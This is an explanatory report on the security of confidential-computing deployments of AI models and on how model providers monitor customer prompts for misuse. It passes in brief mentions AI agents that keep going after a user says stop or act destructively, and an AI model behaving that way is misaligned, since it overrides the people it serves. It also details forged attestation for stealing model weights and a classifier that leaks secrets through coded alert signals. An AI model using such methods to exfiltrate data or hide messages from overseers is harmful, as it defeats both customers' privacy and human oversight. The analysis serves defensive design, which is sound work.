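Reading one server's memory exposes whatever that server is processing. A stolen attestation key can expose secrets that were never on the attacked machine.

Suppose a thief extracts the signing key from an Intel server of their own. They can then sign a report stating that the lab's approved loader is running in a genuine TEE, when an ordinary computer is running whatever they like. The report contains the expected measurements and a public key that the thief created. If the lab's broker accepts any genuine Intel processor, it accepts the report and uses the thief's public key to encrypt the decryption key for the weights. The thief also needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which designs of this kind store on untrusted disks.

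The hospital's notes are exposed in the same way if the thief can direct the hospital's traffic to the false machine. A dishonest service operator could do that easily, since it decides where requests go.

Checking the GPU as well doesn't necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues attacked applications built on dstack, a component that Phala and NEAR AI use. They passed off NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads without any TEE protection. An attacker therefore doesn't have to break into the GPU. Its memory holds plaintext because, according to *CloakLM*, encrypting it would slow every access too much.

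Systems whose machines share a secret are especially exposed. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing that machine's attestation key. Cohere's vaults carry a similar risk because their machines also share keys.

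A key broker cannot directly detect any of this. A valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has it, according to Help Net Security's report on the Weight Custody Manifest. The broker can refuse a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

The researchers demonstrated these attacks on their own equipment and on particular applications. They didn't steal a frontier model or break into a large cloud company's datacentre. The TEE.fail and Battering RAM papers did pass peer review. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists both in the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security.

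### Possession and motive in each arrangement

How worrying the attacks are depends on who has the machine and what that party would gain.

| Who has the machine | Secret it might want | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Customer running a lab's sealed model | Weights | Contract, fear of being caught |
| Large cloud company | Weights or notes | Guards, internal controls, audits, reputation |
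| Lab running its own servers | Notes | Reputation, contract, outside audits |
| Anonymous GPU host | Weights or notes | Very little |

A customer with a sealed model is in the best position to attack it, because it controls the operating system and has plenty of time, with nobody from the lab watching. A hospital would probably never try, but a lab that sells to 100 customers has to worry about the least honest of them, and a competitor could set up a company to pose as a customer. Attackers did something similar in the distillation campaigns described earlier, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

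The customer could also practise on another machine with the same kind of processor, instead of risking damage to the server that runs the model. If the lab's policy accepts any genuine chip, a key from that other machine would work.

A large cloud company also has possession of its servers, but most of its employees never go near them, and those who do work under supervision. Rezabek and colleagues argue that such a company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers. This argument is reasonable for the company as a whole, but weaker for one employee who could sell what they steal. It is weaker still if a government orders the company to cooperate in secret, because the company may then have no choice.

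*Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to check proprietary software without disclosing it, concludes from the TEE.fail results that a party with an incentive to cheat shouldn't have physical access to the machine, even if the formal threat model permits it. The paper recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company, whose datacentres are closely guarded and sometimes in undisclosed locations. Under this rule, a hospital should be cautious about having its notes processed on the lab's servers, and the lab should be cautious about putting its weights on the hospital's. A cloud company that develops competing models isn't a neutral host for the lab either.

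An anonymous host is the worst case for both secrets. Some blockchain-related networks let anyone contribute a machine, located anywhere, if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that uses TDX and processes millions of dollars each month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade on them undetected. A hospital that sent notes to such a host would be relying on attestation alone.

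### The dispute over insiders at Anthropic's compute providers

In October 2025, participants in an online discussion argued about whether Anthropic was keeping its security commitments. Its policy at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, and the dispute was over whether the promise covered attacks by a senior insider at one of those companies.

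The critic said that an Amazon executive who wanted Claude's weights could go to a server and manipulate the hardware to read them, and that nobody they had spoken to in computer security thought an ordinary cloud datacentre would withstand this. The critic also believed that compute providers did not yet have the protections called for in the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. They complained that Anthropic had promised more than it was delivering, whether or not its defences were sensible.

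The other side replied that having to trust someone doesn't prove a breach. Companies routinely make up for such gaps with other controls, and the critic had not examined Anthropic's. As this participant understood it, the weights ran in a locked-down TEE that received keys only when needed, inside a datacentre already designed to limit what insiders could do. The same cloud companies handle top-secret work for the US government. The critic answered that the facilities for that work might be secure enough, but that Claude, as far as they knew, ran in the normal ones.

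The critic had the better technical argument. Researchers disclosed TEE.fail that same month, and an Anthropic research post had acknowledged relying on compute providers for physical security. But neither participant had inspected the facilities or seen the contracts, so the exchange can't establish whether Anthropic broke its commitment. That also depends on whether "corporate espionage" includes an executive at a trusted supplier. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the question of a breach is partly historical, but the physical risk hasn't changed.

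### Enclosures and proof of location

One defense is a tamper-resistant enclosure that could erase the keys when someone breaks in. RAND's standard for the most dangerous models already requires physical protection. The enclosure would have to cover the processor, the memory and the accelerator, and technicians could no longer replace a faulty memory module in the usual way. It also wouldn't stop a thief from forging evidence with a key from an unprotected server elsewhere. To prevent that, the lab's broker would have to accept only chips inside approved enclosures.

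Ordinary attestation can't supply that restriction, because it identifies the chip and the software but not the building. Several schemes add the missing information:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, through a key tied to a registered cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX |
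| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a Trusted Platform Module | Prototype on Intel TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |

The third scheme, by Rezabek and colleagues, combines the TEE's evidence with evidence from the machine's Trusted Platform Module, which the cloud company issues a certificate for. The verifier checks that both pieces of evidence come from the same machine, so an attacker can't pair a report from their own server with a certificate from one of Google's.

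Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simpler scheme, in which the cloud company signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its datacentres. The hospital's software checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence matches the one in the certificate. Sakurai argues that this also stops a thief with a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from, and the cloud company hasn't signed a certificate for the thief's processor.

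The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, while Rezabek and colleagues reported 300 to 550 milliseconds for evidence from a Trusted Platform Module. Sakurai's tests did not measure resistance to attack, and the Arm version ran only in an emulator. When the organisation sells a machine, it also has to revoke the machine's certificate, or the buyer could still pass the machine off as part of the organisation's datacentre.

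Proof of location works well against anonymous hosts, which can't obtain a certificate from a reputable cloud company. It also blocks outsiders who attack servers of their own. It doesn't protect anyone from the company that signs the certificates. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, and Rezabek and colleagues explicitly trust the datacentre. In the sealed-model arrangement, the certificate would only confirm that the server is in the hospital, which is where the lab fears an attack.

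### Restricting the cloud company's own staff

Amazon's Nitro System addresses the insider threat more directly, because it is designed to keep Amazon's own operators out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two kinds of access that a cloud company can restrict: access to the data, for example by connecting remotely to a customer's virtual machine, and access to the controls that shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the machine.

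Outsiders can hardly check such restrictions, so NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro is useful. Together with the promise in the service terms, it gives customers more assurance than the promise alone. The hospital or the lab could sue over a breach, and Amazon would have to explain any difference between the reviewed design and the real one. But a review covers a system as it was at the time, and removing remote access doesn't stop somebody who can reach the hardware.

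Nitro also requires more trust in one company. On a TDX machine, Intel vouches for the processor and the cloud company guards it. With Nitro Enclaves, the program requests its attestation document from Amazon's own hypervisor. This design gives a lab considerable protection against a few untrustworthy Amazon employees, but the lab still has to trust Amazon itself.

### Whether an attack has to be impossible

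Defenders of confidential computing can fairly reply that no security is absolute. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium's aim of making access by a platform's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, a physical attack matters only if somebody would find it worthwhile.

The price of equipment is no longer enough to deter theft. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost about 78,000 times the $1,000 limit that Chuang and colleagues set for their device. A stolen model may be worth much less than it cost to train, and a thief also needs skill, time and access, but a well-funded rival could pay for all three.

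The remaining deterrents are the chance of being caught and the consequences that would follow. A large cloud company could lose its customers' confidence in its whole business, so the consortium's standard is plausible there, at least against theft that the company itself would authorise. An anonymous host can start again under a new name. A customer with a sealed model could lose its contract, but it can work unobserved, and the lab may never find out how a copy of its weights escaped. If a model's theft could endanger other people, a lab would need better physical protection than current servers offer before it put the weights in that customer's building.

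## Whether the model provider should see prompts to detect misuse

If hardware isolation works and the hospital checks it properly, the lab can't read the patient notes. The same isolation also stops the lab from reading the prompts of a customer who is planning a cyberattack, working on a weapon or collecting answers to train a copy of the model.

The lab can still run a classifier inside the TEE. This program, often a small AI model, sorts requests into categories such as harmless and dangerous so that the service can refuse the dangerous ones. It stops someone who asks outright for malware, but it does much less against someone who splits the work across several requests. For example, a user might ask on Monday how a remote-login program reports a wrong password, on Wednesday for a script that tries a list of addresses, and on Friday for help with an error message. The Next Web's *OpenAI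 previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's Houze on a case of this kind, in which each request looks like ordinary research but together they may show "that somebody is actually attempting a cyber attack".

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other patterns that may not be visible in a single request, such as users repeatedly probing the safeguards or coordinating across accounts. An AI agent can also misbehave when the user means no harm, for example by continuing after the user has told it to stop. Distillation, too, can often be detected only across thousands of requests.

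The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to keep some information about earlier requests to detect any of this. The dispute is about who keeps that information and who may look at it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers buy AI services under zero data retention (ZDR), a setting in which the provider does not store their data. Cohere also offers this setting. In June 2026, Anthropic made an exception to ZDR for its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by introducing a 30-day retention rule, which Axios reported.

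*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a 1 September post from Anthropic, explains why the company judged that checking each exchange separately and discarding it immediately wasn't enough. The most sophisticated misuse could spread across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which could involve agents acting destructively on their own. Some attackers used credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic denied wanting the data for training.

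Stolen credentials are the most relevant concern for the hospital, which isn't going to build weapons itself. An intruder using the hospital's access key looks like the hospital to the provider, and the hospital would want to know about the intrusion. But Anthropic gives no figures for how much misuse it found through its stored logs, so outsiders can't judge how much it would have missed without them.

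Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic reports that when a company adds a vendor that stores sensitive data, it may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Some industries also have strict rules about who may see certain records, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Under the rule, the lab's staff, an intruder or a court could gain access to a month of the hospital's patient notes. The restrictions reported at Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which Kerner cited, came after this rule was introduced.

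Anthropic announced a replacement on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says this followed concerns from enterprise users about how Anthropic would store and review their information. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR, so Anthropic temporarily allowed what it had just called insufficient. It may have considered these customers a low risk or feared losing them.

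### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), still uses logs, but the customer can keep them. With every option switched on, it would work like this for the hospital:

1. The record of prompts and answers goes into the hospital's own cloud storage account, under the hospital's encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.
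3. If the systems find something, they send a flag directly to the hospital.
4. The hospital's own staff read the relevant records and decide what happened.

One bank quoted in Anthropic's post says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The Stack reports that customers decide how and where to store the data, but Anthropic still requires monitoring.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* overstates customers' privacy when it promises "complete privacy", the same as under a ZDR policy. Under ZDR, the provider's service leaves no log, whereas EFS leaves one that an intruder or a court could obtain from the hospital. Anthropic's software also has to read that log. Anthropic says the customer's cloud company will charge for reading the data and for egress (data leaving the storage account), which suggests that the text is sent elsewhere for analysis. If it goes to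 an ordinary server, that server's administrators could copy it. The announcement doesn't mention hardware isolation.

The hospital also has to select the right settings, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that are off by default. If it selected only customer-owned storage, Anthropic employees might still review flagged notes.

Eight members of a financial-industry security group helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look at the data. Anthropic is clear about storage and keys, but on human access it says only that EFS requires no review by its employees, which is weaker than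 saying that they can't read the data.

EFS also covers customers who buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, and Anthropic promises them equivalent controls. This changes the arrangement in which the hospital buys the model through a cloud company's API and the lab doesn't see the notes. If the lab also runs the misuse detection there, its software can read the notes.

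By late November, Anthropic had opened a beta version to business customers, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, the companion to Private Inference, on 19 August and began rolling it out in September.

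OpenAI described two places to store prompts and answers. In zero data retention (ZDR) deployments, they stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other option, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, automated systems analyse related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives its category and severity and decides whether to act against the account.

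A customer that disagrees can investigate with its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant ones. It can also share records to explain legitimate work or to help investigate abuse it has confirmed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). An appeal may therefore expose some of the hospital's patient data to OpenAI. If the hospital shares nothing, OpenAI has to decide based on a category and a severity level, and it might suspend an honest hospital or leave a real attacker's access open.

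In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the vendor to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS moves Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

OpenAI's developer documentation shows how Private Safety Processing fits among its other settings:

| Setting | What OpenAI keeps for misuse monitoring | Can its staff read the content? |
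|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs that may include prompts and answers, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI doesn't rule it out |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or answers | No |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or answers, because the customer stores them | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
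| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

The customer doesn't fully control which row applies. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, with advance written notice. It can then move that customer to Private Retention. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead use Safety Retention, under which its staff may read flagged content. A hospital could sign up for ZDR and later be unable to use the newest model on those terms.

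The legal exception for Private Retention seems to conflict with the August promise about keys. If the customer alone could decrypt the logs, a legal order to OpenAI wouldn't let its staff read them. OpenAI may be able to obtain readable text in some circumstances, or it may have written the exception only as a precaution. The hospital should find out which before relying on Private Retention.

American hospitals can sign a healthcare addendum with OpenAI that lets them process protected health information through eligible services even when OpenAI retains it. Retention is not always a legal obstacle for a hospital, then, though it may still be an unwelcome risk. Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover OpenAI's separate file-upload and batch-processing services, so OpenAI could keep copies of records a hospital sends through either one.

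### Images that OpenAI staff still review

OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It scans images when customers submit them and keeps any its classifier flags so that a person can review them. This also applies under ZDR and Private Retention.

The case for an exception is strong, because the harm is severe and the company can't lawfully ignore what it finds. But the exception also applies to content the classifier flags by mistake. A children's hospital might send clinical photographs of injuries or skin conditions, and an OpenAI reviewer could see any that were wrongly flagged. No patient has agreed to that, and the hospital's encryption keys don't prevent it.

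An exception like this also complicates a TEE-based service, because the program inside the TEE would need a way to send readable images out, and an auditor would have to confirm that nothing else could leave that way.

### What each design can miss

The two companies' systems combine features of four basic designs:

| Design | Who can read the prompts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps logs, staff review flagged requests | The lab, and anyone who breaks in or obtains a court order | Schemes that outlast the retention period or use several labs' models |
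| Classifier inside the TEE only blocks | Only the program inside the TEE | Work split across requests, users who keep rephrasing |
| Classifier sends the lab a narrow signal | Only the classifier, if it runs inside a TEE | Misuse it wasn't built to recognise, false alarms that look real |
| Customer keeps logs, automated systems scan them | The customer and the scanning system | Misuse by the customer itself |

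Human review has an advantage when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a hospital sends 200,000 requests a month, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the upper limit that Anthropic gave for its distillation defences. That makes 200 false alarms a month. A reviewer with access to the text could quickly see that a question about nerve agents came from a doctor treating a poisoned farmer. A lab that receives only the label "chemical weapons, high" can't see this, so the hospital's staff have to check the flagged requests themselves. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

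Reviewers also learn about new kinds of misuse by reading prompts. If attackers invent a new way to disguise their requests, someone has to see examples before the lab can train a classifier to catch it. A lab that encrypted everything would have to get those examples from its own testers and from customers who volunteer them. OpenAI won't be in that position soon, because Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans and zero data retention (ZDR) never applied to them.

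A classifier that only blocks gives the hospital the most privacy, since nothing about its requests leaves the TEE except the answers. But it also helps an attacker, who can rephrase a refused request 500 times without the lab learning that one account has had 500 refusals. The program could count refusals and close the account at a limit, but the count would have to survive restarts. If the program stores the encrypted count on the host's disk, whoever runs the host could restore an older copy with a lower number. The lab would also want to know that an account had been closed, which would reveal a little about that account's requests.

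Keeping a count for each type of suspicious request would reveal less than keeping the text, but it would limit what the lab could detect later. If the lab learned that a harmless-looking sequence of questions was the start of an attack, it could search stored text for earlier uses of that sequence, but stored counts wouldn't help if the lab hadn't been counting it.

Customer-held logs work best when the customer is the victim. If an intruder has stolen the hospital's access key, the hospital has good reason to investigate, and it knows better than the lab what its doctors normally ask. The logs work badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because a company set up to copy the model, for example, would receive the warnings about its own campaign. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also gets a signal and can act on it. Anthropic says in its announcement that flags go directly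 to the customer but doesn't describe a separate signal to itself. If it receives none, it depends on customers to report their own misuse.

This is partly why both companies restrict these arrangements to customers they have approved. Vetting customers reduces the need to read what they write but doesn't remove it, because approved companies have dishonest employees, and a well-funded rival could pass the checks under another name. A scheme that uses several unrelated customers' accounts is hard to spot under any of the four designs unless someone compares information across those accounts. A lab with all the logs can compare their text, while a lab with only signals can compare only categories, severities and times.

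### How much a narrow signal can reveal

An AI lab can learn about an organisation from the categories and severity levels of its misuse flags, although a single flag is usually harmless. If a drug company's account repeatedly triggers a category for dangerous pathogens, the lab learns something about the company's research without reading any of its prompts. That matters more if the lab is also developing drugs.

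A dishonest classifier could reveal far more by choosing its signals to encode a message. Suppose there are 16 categories and 4 levels of severity (OpenAI's preview doesn't give the actual numbers), which makes 64 possible signals. Five signals in a row would have 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations, enough to cover the 1 billion possible values of a nine-digit US Social Security number. Five alerts that each looked like an ordinary warning could therefore send one patient's number to anyone who knew the code.

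A service could limit this with a small program, or gate, between the classifier and the network. The gate would accept only the 64 agreed values, one of which would mean "nothing to report". It would send exactly one value a week for each customer, always at the same hour. Each value carries 6 bits, since 64 is 2 to the sixth power, so even a malicious classifier could leak no more than 312 bits a year this way. That is enough for about ten Social Security numbers but far too little to copy the hospital's notes.

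The gate would be short and contain no secrets, so the hospital could have it inspected even if the lab kept the classifier confidential. Tyche uses the same idea of confining the program that nobody can inspect. The weekly signal could come too late, because an attack on a company's network might be over in an afternoon. The classifier would therefore have to block dangerous requests immediately inside the TEE and leave only the decision about the account to the weekly signal. Blocking a request would also reveal some information, but only to the customer.

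However, even a small channel can leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a named politician is a patient at the hospital. If the lab can change the classifier to look for that name and report a false "fraud, low" when it finds it, one signal gives the answer. Limiting the size of the signal protects the notes as a whole, but protecting an individual patient also requires controlling what the classifier looks for.

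### Who may change the classifier

Labs need to change their classifiers often, sometimes within hours of discovering a new attack. They also have good reason to keep the classifiers secret, because an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it until one got through. But the hospital would like an auditor to read each version of the classifier before it goes into use.

If every customer had to approve every change to the classifier, the slowest would leave a known gap open, and a malicious customer would refuse any change that might catch it. If the lab can change the classifier alone, a rogue employee, an intruder or a government could turn it into a tool for searching customers' prompts. A public log of versions, like the one Cohere uses, would reveal a special version made for one hospital, but it would not reveal a politician's name hidden in a version sent to everyone.

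The most practical compromise seems to be an auditor who sees each new version under a confidentiality agreement. The lab could apply urgent changes first and submit them for review within a few days, though the hospital would have to rely on the lab until then. If the classifier is a large neural network, the auditor can't read its rules because they are spread across its weights. The auditor could test how it responds to names, diagnoses and other things it should ignore, but might miss a hidden trigger.

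### How each side can check the other

Attestation would be the most useful evidence for the hospital. If the classifier ran in a TEE, the hospital's software could check the hashes of the classifier and the gate before sending any notes, just as it checks the inference program. Without attestation, the hospital has only OpenAI's word that its systems are set up to show staff just a category and a severity. That may well be true, but the hospital can't confirm it from the alerts it receives. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that the difficulty is verifying it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, also lists abuse monitoring among the systems that users of private AI clouds still have to trust.

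OpenAI has shown interest in the stronger version. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support misuse detection without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. These are the cases in which a person is most likely to need readable text or a changed program.

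If the hospital stores the logs, the lab also needs to know that they are complete and unaltered. A dishonest customer could delete the incriminating exchanges before the scan or replace them with harmless ones. The service could make this detectable by computing a hash of each exchange as it happens and sending only the hash to the lab. When the scanner later reads the log, it would compute the hashes again, and a missing or altered entry would leave one of the lab's hashes without a match. The service should mix a random number into each hash and store that number with the log. Otherwise, the lab could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

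The same check would help with appeals, because the lab could confirm that the records a customer submits are authentic. It wouldn't show whether the customer had left out other records that change their meaning. Neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement describes such a check. Without one, a lab can reasonably trust a hospital's logs when looking for a thief who has stolen the hospital's access key, but it has much less reason to trust a customer's logs when that customer is the suspect.
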